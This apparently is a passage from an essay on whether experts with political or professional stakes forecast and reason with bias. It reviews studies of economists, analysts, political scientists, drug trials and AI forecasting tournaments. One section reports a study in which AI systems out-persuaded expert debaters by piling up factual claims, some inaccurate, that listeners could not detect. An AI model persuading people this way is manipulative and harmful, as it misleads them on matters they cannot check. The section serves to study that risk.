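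One episode in the draft fits this explanation. Inflation had been close to 2% for most of the period but became much harder to predict during the recovery from the pandemic. As it rose under President Biden, Republican economists began to forecast higher inflation than Democrats did. But the draft also mentions a rival explanation, that economists may think politicians affect growth more than they affect the other variables.

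The priors may come from an economic theory, since Republican forecasters became more optimistic when tax cuts were prominent in public debate. In Wake Forest University's *Are professional economists truly objective when forecasting GDP?*, Lakdawala says the evidence suggests that Republican economists "genuinely believe" tax cuts do more for growth than Democratic economists think they do. The article puts the gap at 10–15% of average growth, which is noticeable but no reason to ignore an economist.

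If the model is right, allegiance should affect forecasts most when there is little data to base them on. Experts have much less evidence for forecasting the state of AI research at the end of 2028 than for forecasting economic growth in six months, so they will rely more on their priors. The gap between AI experts should then be larger than the gap between these economists, even if the AI experts are no more partisan.

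### Analysts and chief executives

Financial analysts who forecast company earnings have strong reasons to be accurate, since their forecasts are on record and the company soon announces the true figure. *Forecasting in a Polarized World* (Duchin and Lee, 2026) used voter registrations to compare analysts who shared the chief executive's party with analysts from a different party who covered the same company in the same year. Analysts from a different party forecast earnings about 9–10% lower, relative to the median forecast, and their errors were 12–15% larger. Because the lower forecasts were also less accurate, the gap seems to come from too much pessimism among these analysts rather than too much optimism among the others.

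Several checks support the view that party affects forecasts. Republican and Democratic analysts covered similar companies. When a company appointed a new chief executive, analysts from the opposite party lowered their forecasts by about 28% compared with analysts from the executive's own party. The two groups' forecasts had not begun to diverge before the appointment. The previous chief executive's party made no difference.

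The effect looks smaller on other measures. Duchin and Lee also compared forecasts by the same analyst for companies whose chief executives belonged to different parties. Forecasts for politically mismatched companies were lower by at most 0.032 standard deviations, and the difference in accuracy was no longer significant when they looked only at Democrats and Republicans. Even in the comparison within companies, the gap was only about 0.04 standard deviations. Percentages can be misleading here because some companies earn close to nothing per share, so a one-cent difference is a large percentage.

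Analysts' politics probably affects their forecasts more through their beliefs about the economy than through their view of a particular chief executive. Duchin and Lee used a language model to classify what executives said in earnings calls. When a chief executive was gloomy about the company, analysts from the other party reacted more strongly than analysts from the same party, but they reacted less strongly when the gloom was about the national economy. Duchin and Lee argue that analysts don't need to know the chief executive's party for this to happen, because their own politics affects what they believe about the economy and therefore which statements they find convincing.

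Investors didn't correct for any of this, since share prices responded about as strongly to revised forecasts from mismatched analysts as to those from matched ones. Analysts whose politics differed from their colleagues' were also more likely to leave, and nearly 70% of the analysts who left went to firms whose analysts shared their party. Kelly's warning that agreement can reflect who survived therefore applies to brokerages too, and the same sorting could easily happen between AI laboratories and universities.

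### Political scientists and threats to democracy

Bright Line Watch is a group of political scientists who monitor American democracy and regularly ask colleagues how likely various threats to it are. In late 2024 the political scientist Andrew Little worked with the group to compare past forecasts with what had happened. *The Accuracy of Expert Forecasts of Negative Democratic Events* covers 69 events that were clearly bad for democracy, with an average of 254 forecasts each. The experts gave these events an average probability of about 45%, but only 22% occurred. In the October 2024 survey the figures were 44% and 11%.

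This is the largest bias in any of these studies, but Little didn't compare experts by party, so it isn't a direct measure of allegiance. American political scientists lean heavily towards the Democrats, and many of the events were things Donald Trump might do, so partisanship is a plausible cause. The experts who rated American democracy lowest were the most pessimistic about its future, and their forecasts were only slightly better than chance. Specialists in American politics were the most accurate, although they too overestimated the threats by almost 20 points. Unlike Tetlock's hedgehogs, these specialists seem to have benefited from knowing the subject.

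If an expert's bias is this regular, a reader can try to correct for it. Little first grouped the individual forecasts by their stated probability. Events that an expert had put below 10% happened 3% of the time, those at 40–50% happened less than 25% of the time, and those above 90% happened 61% of the time. He then fitted a smooth curve relating forecasts to outcomes, which can convert a new forecast into a corrected probability.

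He fitted a second curve to the median forecast for each event. Of the 40 events with a median below 50%, one happened. Of the 16 above 75%, 13 happened. If the 22% of the 69 events that happened comes to 15, only about one of the 13 events in between happened. The curve therefore lowers forecasts most in the middle of the scale. It turns 50% into 14%, 65% into 30% and 70% into 41%, but 80% into 65%.

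The Brier scores improved with each step:

| | Before adjustment | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Individual forecasts | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| Median forecast | 0.17 | 0.10 |

Little compares these with the 0.25 that somebody would get by always saying 50%. A harder comparison is with somebody who knows only that 22% of such events happen and says 22% every time. That person would score 0.22 × 0.78, or about 0.17. The individual experts did worse than this before adjustment, and their median did no better, in spite of everything they knew. (Nobody could have known the 22% in advance, of course, but a guess of 30% would have scored 0.18.)

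Most of the improvement came from correcting one shared error. An average error of 23 percentage points adds 0.23², or about 0.05, to a Brier score. Removing it would take the individual forecasts from 0.20 to about 0.15, and the curve took them to 0.14. Taking the median couldn't correct this error, because a median removes only errors that differ from person to person. Averaging had helped Tetlock's hedgehogs because they were wrong in different directions, but these political scientists mostly erred in the same direction.

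The experts whose forecasts were adjusted also knew a lot. A score of 0.10 is far better than 0.17, and it was possible only because the events they considered most likely were in fact the most likely. A reader who dismissed their forecasts as biased would have lost this information.

### The adjustment on new events

Little scored the curves on the same 69 events he used to fit them, and he describes no test on other events. A flexible curve can fit noise as well as real patterns, so the 0.10 figure probably makes the curves look more accurate than they are. The 69 outcomes also weren't independent, as Little acknowledges. For example, some of the October 2024 questions were about how Trump would respond to the vote count, and his victory probably settled several of them at once.

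Forecasts made since then provide a better test. In November 2024 the experts gave a 50% chance that the Senate parliamentarian would lose her post by the end of June 2025. The adjustment lowered this to 14%, and she kept the post. Bright Line Watch's *Accelerated transgressions in the second Trump presidency* (2025) compares the experts with users of Metaculus, a website where anyone can enter forecasts and win prizes for accurate ones. The experts gave a 51% chance, and Metaculus users a 20% chance, that during 2025 Trump would invoke the Insurrection Act, which allows a president to use troops inside the country. For Trump adjourning Congress, the figures were 40% and 8%. Neither happened. After adjustment, the experts' forecasts were much closer to those on Metaculus.

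In September 2025 the group asked about events that might happen before the end of 2026. Bright Line Watch's *Violence, redistricting, and democratic norms in Trump's America* (2025) gives the adjusted forecasts, and its *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026) lets us check them against events up to August 2026. We calculated the three raw figures marked "about" by reversing the adjustment.

| Event | Experts' median | Adjusted | Happened by August 2026? |
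|---|---|---|---|
| Suspension of habeas corpus (the right to challenge detention in court) | 50% | 14% | No |
| Trump invokes the Insurrection Act | 65% | 30% | No |
| A US citizen sent to prison abroad | 70% | 41% | No |
| Major economic data altered or delayed | 80% | 65% | No |
| An order not to enforce a court ruling | about 75% | 53% | No |
| Attempt to revoke citizenship for later conduct | about 75% | 53% | Yes |
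| Justice Department bends its procedures to pursue a critic of the president | about 70% | 41% | Yes |

The five events marked "No" could still happen before the end of December. If none of them does, the raw forecasts will score 0.36 and the adjusted ones 0.22. If the two that the experts thought most likely (the data tampering and the order about a court ruling) do happen, the scores will be 0.20 and 0.17. The adjustment helps in both cases, but neither adjusted score is close to 0.10, and seven events are too few to say much about how well it works in general.

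In the last row, the adjustment made the experts' forecast less accurate. They had rightly thought it likely that the Justice Department would pursue one of the president's critics, and Metaculus users gave that a 67% chance. Little had fitted his curve to events from before Trump's second term. If that term is worse for democracy than the earlier years were, forecasts that used to be too gloomy may now be about right. Bright Line Watch reported that 11 of the 37 threats it was tracking for 2025–26 (30%) had already happened by August 2026, with more than four months to go. The earlier 22% covered a different list of events, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable.

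Forecasters other than political scientists have also been too gloomy about American democracy. Metaculus users expected political scientists to rate it at 50 out of 100 at the end of 2025, and Mantic, an AI forecasting system, forecast a rating of 52. Bright Line Watch's *The Persistence of Diminished Democracy in a Second Trump Presidency* (2026) reports that the actual rating was 60, although it fell to 56 within days, after American forces captured the president of Venezuela.

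### Motive, theory and the choice of questions

We can't tell from these studies whether the experts were biased because they wanted something to be true. An economist who thinks that tax cuts raise growth will forecast more growth under a president who cuts taxes, and may have no wish to flatter that president. The economist might have become a Republican because of the theory, or might have been drawn to the theory because other Republicans held it, which would be closer to what Kahan calls identity-protective cognition. The forecasts would look the same in all these cases.

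Poor accuracy doesn't prove wishful thinking, since a mistaken theory also makes forecasts worse. Duchin and Lee come closest to isolating the effect of allegiance, because they compare the same analyst's forecasts for the same company before and after a new chief executive arrives. But they favour the explanation that analysts interpret information through their existing beliefs, which doesn't require a motive.

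We can use Little's curve to correct a political scientist's next forecast about American democracy without knowing whether the pessimism comes from dread or from a theory about how democracies die. But the cause matters when the subject changes. A bias from a theory about tax cuts will disappear when the same economist forecasts something unrelated to taxes, whereas a bias from wanting one's party to succeed will appear wherever the party has something at stake.

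The choice of questions can also make experts look biased. The surveys included too few neutral or good events, so Little analysed only bad ones and couldn't test whether experts overestimate threats in particular or everything on a list of dramatic possibilities. Some experts may also say 50% when they mean that they have no idea, which will look like pessimism if most of the events are unlikely.

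People who write forecasting questions can also favour one side. *The Metaculus Democracy Threat Index*, a post on Astral Codex Ten, discusses a question about whether government departments will reward companies that spend money on causes linked to the president. The question explicitly counts money spent on a cryptocurrency, which the post describes as so far a uniquely Republican form of corruption. Leaving it out would have biased the question against Democrats, but including it might mean that the question writers searched harder for Republican misdeeds, which the post concludes would be hard to disprove.

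Growth and earnings forecasts largely avoid this problem, because every quarter has a growth figure and nobody can pick only the bad quarters. This may partly explain why the gaps in those studies look small compared with Little's 23 points. AI forecasts are more like the democracy surveys, because somebody has to decide whether to ask about a benchmark, a lost job or a catastrophe, and that person usually has a view about AI.

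We therefore shouldn't apply a discount from one of these studies to an AI expert. Little's curve would turn Clark's 60% into about 25%, which happens to match our imaginary reader's estimate after hearing both sides. But the curve describes how one group of political scientists overestimated one list of threats, and Clark's forecast isn't on a list like that. To build a curve for AI experts, we would need many of their past forecasts on questions that neither camp had chosen, and we would have to assume the next few years will resemble the last few.

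These studies also mostly measure forecasts given as numbers without reasons. Bright Line Watch didn't ask its experts for their reasons in July 2026 because there wasn't time in the survey. An expert who has to write down their reasons might notice a weak step and change the number, or might find better reasons for the number they already had.

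## Whether showing the reasoning removes the bias

Experts with a stake might do less biased work when they have to show their reasoning, because other people can then find the mistakes. If so, readers can follow the first view and discount only what experts ask them to take on trust. If experts can show all their work and still slant it, the second view is right that readers should discount arguments too, though this will only help readers who can judge how much to discount them.

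### Drug trials

Medicine has a great deal of evidence on this, because a published drug trial normally states its method, its results and who paid for it. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) is a Cochrane review, a systematic summary of the research on a medical question. It found 75 papers comparing trials sponsored by the manufacturer of a drug or device with trials that had other sponsors. The papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

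The manufacturers' trials were 1.27 times as likely as independent trials to report favourable results about how well the product worked. If half of independent trials were favourable, about 64% of the manufacturers' trials would be. The data on harmful side effects were too sparse to show whether sponsorship made a difference.

The manufacturers' trials were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable conclusion. A trial's conclusion is what the researchers say its results mean. Lundh and colleagues found that conclusions agreed with results 0.83 times as often in sponsored studies as in independent ones. If the two agreed in 90 of every 100 independent studies, they would agree in about 75 of every 100 sponsored ones. This estimate comes from six papers. A reader can easily catch such a mismatch by comparing a paper's last paragraph with its tables.

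Bias in the results is much harder to catch. The review's journal version, *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2018), found that on the usual checklist for detecting bias, the manufacturers' trials did no worse than the others at assigning patients to groups at random, keeping track of them or reporting every outcome. They did better at blinding, which means keeping patients and staff from knowing who is getting the treatment. A reader who relied on the checklist would have rated the sponsored trials slightly higher than the others, even though their results favoured the sponsor more often. Lundh and colleagues concluded that standard assessments of bias can't explain the difference.

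Sponsors can influence a trial before any of the steps on the checklist. Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017) lists framing the question and designing the study, among other ways. A company might test its new drug against a placebo when doctors want to know whether it works better than the drug they already prescribe. The trial could answer the company's question correctly and still mislead the doctors. Part of the difference in results may be innocent, since companies have good reason to pay for trials of products they expect to work.

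Publishing more of the reasoning doesn't seem to have removed the bias in industry-funded clinical trials. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covers 409 trials with at least some industry funding. The results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials funded only by industry and 80% of those with mixed funding. Researchers had made the full protocol (the detailed plan for the trial) available for 359 trials. Of those, 90% favoured the sponsor, compared with 84% of the 50 trials without an available protocol. That difference could easily be chance, but it gives no sign that openness made the results less favourable. These were also the most cited trials, and doctors may cite favourable results more often, so the percentages are probably higher than for trials in general.

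### Seventy-one teams with the same data

*Ideological bias in the production of research findings* (Borjas and Breznau, 2026) examines researchers who, unlike drug companies, could not choose their question or their data. In an earlier experiment run by Breznau and two colleagues, 158 researchers in 71 teams used the same surveys to test whether immigration reduces public support for social programmes. Before they began, the researchers said whether they thought immigration laws should be tougher or more relaxed.

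The teams estimated 1,253 statistical models, and their answers ranged from a strongly negative effect of immigration to a strongly positive one. Borjas and Breznau found that the estimates tended to match the teams' politics. Of the anti-immigration teams' estimates, 11.9% were negative and statistically significant, compared with 2.8% of the pro-immigration teams' estimates. The two groups' average estimates were close together, but after adjustment for the researchers' disciplines and experience, the gap was as large as that between the 16th and 63rd percentiles of all estimates.

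Five choices about method accounted for 68% of this gap. They included whether to measure immigration by the number of foreign-born residents or the number of people arriving each year, whether to use every available country, and whether to include the 2016 survey. A reasonable researcher could defend either option for each. No single choice made much difference, but certain combinations did, and only anti-immigration teams used the combinations that gave the most negative results.

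Breznau and his colleagues originally reported that the researchers' characteristics didn't explain the differences in their results. Borjas and Breznau argue that the earlier analysis missed the effect of politics because it adjusted for the teams' choice of model. If politics affects an estimate only through a team's choice of model, teams that chose the same model will get similar estimates whatever their politics, so adjusting for the model would hide the bias completely.

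The experiment also included a blind review, in which four or five other participants scored a description of each team's method without knowing the results or who had written it. On a scale where the average is zero, moderate teams scored 0.35, anti-immigration teams 0.03 and pro-immigration teams −0.33. Other experts could apparently see something unusual in the methods of teams with strong views. But the reviewers may simply have preferred conventional methods, which aren't always the most accurate.

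Other researchers soon challenged the main finding. Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings*, say that it depends on a coding error that effectively excluded 80 estimates from four teams whose results contradicted it. When they corrected the error, the effect of ideology was no longer statistically significant. The blog post *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research* explains that the four teams dropped out because the analysis compared teams with others from a similar mix of disciplines, and there were no other teams in their categories.

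Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl*, reply that the claim of a coding error is "simply false". The two sides may disagree partly about whether an unusual way of sorting teams counts as an error, but they also disagree about how often the effect appears. Borjas and Breznau tried 883 versions of their analysis and found it in 88% of them, while Auspurg and Brüderl tried 84 versions and found it in three. Both pairs had the same data and published their reasoning, and each had a reputation to protect.

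In another version of the reply, Breznau and Borjas (2026) accuse their critics of bias. They note that Auspurg and Brüderl have re-examined more than ten studies and found every one unreliable. But people usually re-examine studies they already doubt, so this record is less suspicious than it would be if the critics had picked the studies at random. The accusation is also irrelevant to whether the analysis should have included the four teams.

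The study is weak evidence that politics biased the estimates, because it had only nine anti-immigration teams and the dispute about its analysis is unresolved. It is much better evidence that researchers can get very different answers from the same data by making defensible choices, and neither side disputes that. An expert with a stake therefore has plenty of room to choose a favourable answer without making an identifiable mistake. METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic leaves similar room for choice.

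### Four numbers in a table

People's loyalties can affect how they read data, even when the data fit in a small table and have only one correct reading. In *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017) gave 1,111 American adults the results of an invented study. Some were told it tested whether a skin cream helped a rash, and others that it tested whether banning concealed handguns reduced crime. The numbers were the same in both versions, and the researchers switched the column headings to change which answer was correct.

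Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming ideology-consistent biases*, used a similar table from an invented study of towns' rules on Muslim prayer rooms, and also chose numbers that would mislead a hasty reader. Support for extremism had risen in 181 of the towns that relaxed their rules and fallen in 61. Among towns that kept their old rules, it had risen in 87 and fallen in 17. Support was therefore less likely to rise where the rules had been relaxed (75% of towns) than where they hadn't (84%), but a reader who compared only 181 with 87 would conclude the opposite.

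In the experiment by Kahan and colleagues, 59% of participants got the answer wrong. People who scored high on a test of numerical ability did better on the skin cream problem, whatever their politics. On the handgun ban problem, they were 45 percentage points more likely to find the correct answer when it suited their politics than when it didn't. For people with low scores, the gap was 25 points. Kahan and colleagues concluded that numerate people use their ability selectively. They accept the quick answer if they like it, but otherwise do the calculation and discover that it is wrong.

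This finding has not held up well. If it is right, the people best able to analyse evidence are also the best at bending it, which is bad news for anyone who relies on experts. *Reasons and the "Motivated Numeracy Effect"* (Ballarini and Sloman, 2017) found motivated reasoning in general but no larger effect among numerate people. *Key Insight* (2017), a guest post on the blog of Kahan's research group, the Cultural Cognition Project, questioned whether that study was a convincing replication. The original researchers also argued that failed replications might have used samples too small or too unlike the American public.

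Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, designed a study to meet that objection. They tested five political topics on 2,355 people from a nationally representative panel, which one of the original researchers had confirmed was suitable. Numerical ability helped people equally whether or not the correct answer suited their politics. On gun control, the original topic, the gap between welcome and unwelcome answers was larger among the less numerate. Of the other independent replications they list, one succeeded, six failed and three had mixed results.

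Stagnaro and colleagues found that people of all abilities were 9.3 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the answer suited their side. Skill therefore seems to make people more accurate without increasing or removing the bias. The participants were members of the public with little reason to try hard, so experts working in their own field might do better, but it would be rash to assume that the bias disappears.

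The way someone presents the evidence can reduce the bias. When Gustafsson and colleagues showed people the same table again, explaining how to do the calculation reduced the bias only slightly, but adding the percentages to the table reduced it substantially. An expert who wants unsympathetic readers to reach the right answer should therefore do the relevant calculation for them. But the expert must then choose which figures to report, and someone with a stake could truthfully report that extremism rose in 181 towns and fell in only 61.

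### Which steps a reader can check

An expert's stake in the answer can affect the choice of question, data and model, as well as how the results are summarized. Readers are much more likely to notice the effect at some of these steps than at others.

| Step | How someone could slant it | What a reader can do |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Test a drug against a placebo instead of the usual treatment | Decide which question matters before seeing the answer |
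| Data | Leave out some countries or years | Look for what is missing, if it is public |
| Model | Count new arrivals instead of foreign-born residents | Try the other options, if the data are available |
| Summary | Claim more than the results support | Compare the summary with the results |

Checking works best on the summary and on simple arithmetic, because everything a reader needs is on the page. Checking the model takes skill and access to data that are often private. Only five of the 409 highly cited drug trials had data that were directly available. The choice of question is the hardest step to check, because someone can choose a convenient question and then answer it without making any mistakes.

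Showing the reasoning removes the bias from the steps a reader can repeat, but not from the choices made before them. A reader who can confirm a laboratory's benchmark score should count it in full, but the laboratory may have picked a benchmark on which its system does well.

Before looking at any scores, readers can borrow from blind review and write down what they would expect an AI system to do if it were close to replacing researchers. They will then more easily notice when an expert has answered a different question.

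### How readers respond to a known stake

Doctors discount industry-funded research even when its methods are rigorous. In *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures*, Kesselheim and colleagues (2012) showed 269 American physicians summaries of trials of invented drugs. They varied the rigour of the trials and the stated source of funding, which was a drug company, the National Institutes of Health (the government's medical research agency), or not mentioned. The doctors could tell good trials from bad ones. But they rated both kinds as less rigorous when a company had funded them, and the odds that they would prescribe the drug were about half what they were when the government had funded the trial.

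The *New England Journal of Medicine* published the study with an editorial by its editor, Jeffrey Drazen. *Believe the Data* urged readers to judge a trial by its design and the quality of its data, whoever had paid for it. That is the first view applied to medicine, and it would be good advice if the usual checks could detect the effect of sponsorship.

The Cochrane review suggests that these checks can't remove all the bias, so some discount is reasonable even for a trial that passes them all. Suppose half of all drugs work, and independent trials give favourable results for 80% of the drugs that work and 20% of those that don't. Half of these trials will then be favourable. If sponsored trials are favourable 1.27 times as often, their figures might be 90% and 37%. A favourable result should then raise a reader's confidence that the drug works from 50% to 80% if the trial is independent,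 but only to 71% if the manufacturer sponsored it. The share of drugs that work and the rates for independent trials are invented, and the extra favourable results could be divided differently between good and bad drugs, but the example shows that a sponsored trial can deserve a discount and still be strong evidence.

Readers who hear about a stake may discount much more than that. In *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims promoted by scientists* (Barnes et al., 2018), 439 students and 199 other adults read a series of scientific claims, each followed by a criticism. Some criticisms attacked the evidence and others attacked the scientist. Attacks on the scientist could lower belief in a claim as much as attacks on the evidence, and accusing the scientist of a conflict of interest lowered it about as much as accusing them of fraud.

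An accusation of inventing data should damage a scientist's claim more than an accusation of having a conflict of interest, because invented data can't support the claim, while a scientist with a conflict may have excellent data. If readers of AI forecasts treat the two accusations alike, each camp can do as much damage by mentioning the other's shares or threatened profession as by finding an error in its argument, with far less work.

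In other circumstances people discount too little. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) describes an experiment in which people saw a jar of coins from a distance and guessed how much money it held. An adviser who had examined the jar more closely suggested a figure. The guessers earned more if they were accurate, but some advisers earned more if the guess was high.

When these advisers had to disclose how they were paid, they suggested even higher figures than advisers who kept it secret. The guessers discounted the advice more after a disclosure, but not enough to make up for the extra exaggeration, so their guesses were worse than if they hadn't known about the conflict. Cain and colleagues suggest that disclosure may make advisers feel free to exaggerate because the listener has been warned. Advisers may also exaggerate to offset the discount they expect.

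The guessers may have discounted less than the doctors because they had so little else to go on. They could hardly see the coins, and it is hard to ignore $25 once somebody has suggested it. The advisers also gave no reasons, so the experiment tested unargued judgements. A reader who learns that Clark co-founded Anthropic is in a similar position with the 60%. Knowing about the stake doesn't tell the reader what Clark would have said without it, and the reader still starts from 60% and adjusts down.

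These experiments suggest that people respond to a stake without having much idea of how large its effect is. They don't show a general tendency to discount too much or too little.

### Persuasive arguments and true ones

Readers can rely on how convincing each expert's argument is, instead of estimating a discount for bias, only if accurate arguments are more convincing than inaccurate ones. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI systems and people could change strangers' minds about ten British policy questions. The persuaders were told which side to argue, so their success depended on skill as well as the merits of the case.

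The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the questions and spent about eight hours preparing. They moved people's opinions an average of 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and the AI systems moved them 4.6 points more. Of the people who initially opposed the AI's position, 48% ended up supporting it.

The AI systems' main advantage seems to have been the amount of information they produced. They wrote 294 words per reply and answered almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it was no more persuasive than debaters who had received extra coaching. The limit also cut its factual claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasiveness,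 while the number of accurate claims explained 75%.

People could hardly tell which persuaders were making things up. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether the listener thought they had lied or invented something. People who heard more inaccurate claims were as likely as others to feel they had learned a lot. This is unsurprising, because a typical conversation contained 37 claims in 14 minutes, or about one every 23 seconds, which left no time to check them.

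Hackenburg and colleagues compared averages for only 13 groups, so the difference between 89% and 75% may not be very reliable. The policy questions also depended partly on values, so they often had no correct answer. But the findings suggest that readers can't rely on how convinced they feel to judge an argument. Scott Alexander had the same trouble with Velikovsky, even though he was reading books at his own pace. An expert with a stake can also now use AI to add any number of facts to an essay, which will make it more persuasive without necessarily making it more accurate.

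Readers of an essay can stop and check its claims. Few will check every claim in an essay that makes 37, but if 30% are wrong, a reader who picks five at random has about an 83% chance of finding at least one error. The reader should choose which claims to check, because the expert will naturally point to the best-supported ones.

Waiting also weakens the effect of a persuasive conversation. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on participants' opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Presumably they had forgotten the accurate claims along with the inaccurate ones.

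## What AI forecasting tournaments show about opposed camps

Since 2022, researchers have asked people who disagree about AI to forecast the same events. Many of those forecasts can now be checked to see whether one camp has been more accurate. In two of the studies, the camps also spent weeks or months arguing with each other, so we can see whether anyone changed their mind.

None of these studies measured identity stakes, or how much people would lose by being wrong. The researchers grouped people by profession, forecasting record or existing opinion about AI. Profession and camp are only rough substitutes for a stake. A professor may own shares in an AI company. Of two people who think catastrophe is likely, one may have built a career on the idea and the other may have come across it last month.

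### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 people forecast threats to humanity, including AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Some were specialists in these subjects, and the others were *superforecasters*, generalists chosen because they had been among the most accurate forecasters in earlier tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a four-stage process that gave participants incentives to forecast accurately and to write explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

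The groups disagreed most sharply about AI. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report that the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%.

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what AI went on to achieve:

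| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated how fast AI would progress, the superforecasters more than the experts. The superforecasters expected AI to win its first olympiad gold in 2035, and the experts expected it in 2030.

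Each result was between 2.2 and 3.7 times as probable on the experts' forecasts as on the superforecasters'. If the four results were independent, we could multiply the ratios:

2.3 × 3.5 × 2.2 × 3.7 ≈ 65.

That would be strong evidence that the experts had a better idea of how fast AI would progress. But the four results are closely related, because anyone who expected AI to improve quickly in general would have done better on all of them. If we count them as a single surprise, the ratio is only about 3.

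Most of the 38 questions weren't about AI, and the experts did worse than the superforecasters on two about climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The median expert had forecast $3.50 and the median superforecaster $4.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.60 million from experts and 0.32 million from superforecasters.

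In both fields, the specialists expected more technical progress than the generalists. This may be because they had a stake in the technology, or because optimistic people are more likely to choose such work. Either way, the tendency made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about hydrogen. So a reader who knows that specialists tend to expect more progress still can't tell whether they expect too much.

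Across all 38 questions, the superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. The most accurate group of participants beat the least accurate by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. But individual participants, like Tetlock's experts, failed to beat two simple rules, one that always forecasts no change and one that extends the current trend. These rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. People who expect little to change do well on a test like that, so it may make sceptics about AI look better than they are.

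The correlations between participants' accuracy and their views on long-term risks were all close to zero, so the scores don't help readers choose between the 3% and the 0.38%. Most of the questions were about subjects other than AI, so the scores also provide little evidence about whether people who are good at forecasting AI tend to be more or less worried about it. Better evidence should arrive in 2030, when more questions resolve. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%.

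### A survey of fast-progress forecasters

In the AI Digest survey, 421 people forecast how AI would progress during 2025. Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, analysed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. Most forecasters were early in their careers and belonged to what this report calls the fast-progress and risk-concerned camps. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, and 90% expected it by 2040. Three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that the result would be extremely bad, such as human extinction.

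| | When the survey opened | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; 1 is the human baseline) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
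| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name computers or advancing technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

(The starting scores include results from OpenAI's o3 model, which came out while the survey was open, so some people forecast from lower ones.)

The forecasts for the benchmarks were good, apart from Cybench, but the median forecast for revenue was only about half the real figure. Part of the miss came from the outdated starting point of $4.7 billion, which relied on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. The true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. But many forecasters expected revenue to double or triple in a year, and tripling $6.4 billion gives only $19.2 billion. Forecasters who gave 80% confidence ranges were also overconfident here, as only 58% of the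 ranges contained the answer.

Wishful thinking doesn't explain these errors very well. People who worry about AI might like to believe that the public will soon share their worries, and they did overestimate public concern. But people who expect fast progress would presumably like revenue to grow rapidly, and they underestimated its growth. They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating from medium to high for the risk that its models could help someone make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. OpenAI did raise it.

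Epoch AI compared people who expected machines to surpass human workers by 2030 with people who expected it later. The first group tended to forecast higher benchmark scores but was no more accurate. Its average accuracy score was −0.014, compared with 0.059 for the others, on a scale where higher is better and individuals ranged from about −6 to 2. If the groups were equally good, a gap at least this large would appear by chance about 39% of the time.

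This comparison included few real slow-progress forecasters, because nearly everyone in the survey expected such machines by 2040. It also covered only benchmarks. Clark and our imaginary professor, for example, might forecast the same benchmark scores but disagree by decades about when AI will replace researchers, because they disagree about what the scores mean. The choice of questions could also have affected the result, since the survey tracked developments that people who find *AI 2027* plausible consider important. A sceptic might have asked how many companies would give up on an AI project during the year.

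### Differences between professions

A panel that began in June 2025 includes more people who doubt that AI will progress quickly. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports forecasts by 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people working in the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. The panel also has 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. Participants answer questions roughly every month and can win prizes for accuracy.

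Murphy and colleagues found no sign of a wide gap between industry staff's forecasts and everyone else's. If jobs determined people's forecasts, industry staff should expect much more progress than economists. The researchers compared each pair of professions on every forecast that clearly implied faster or slower progress. Only 32 of the 408 comparisons (7.8%) showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 20. The groups were small, so the researchers may have missed modest differences.

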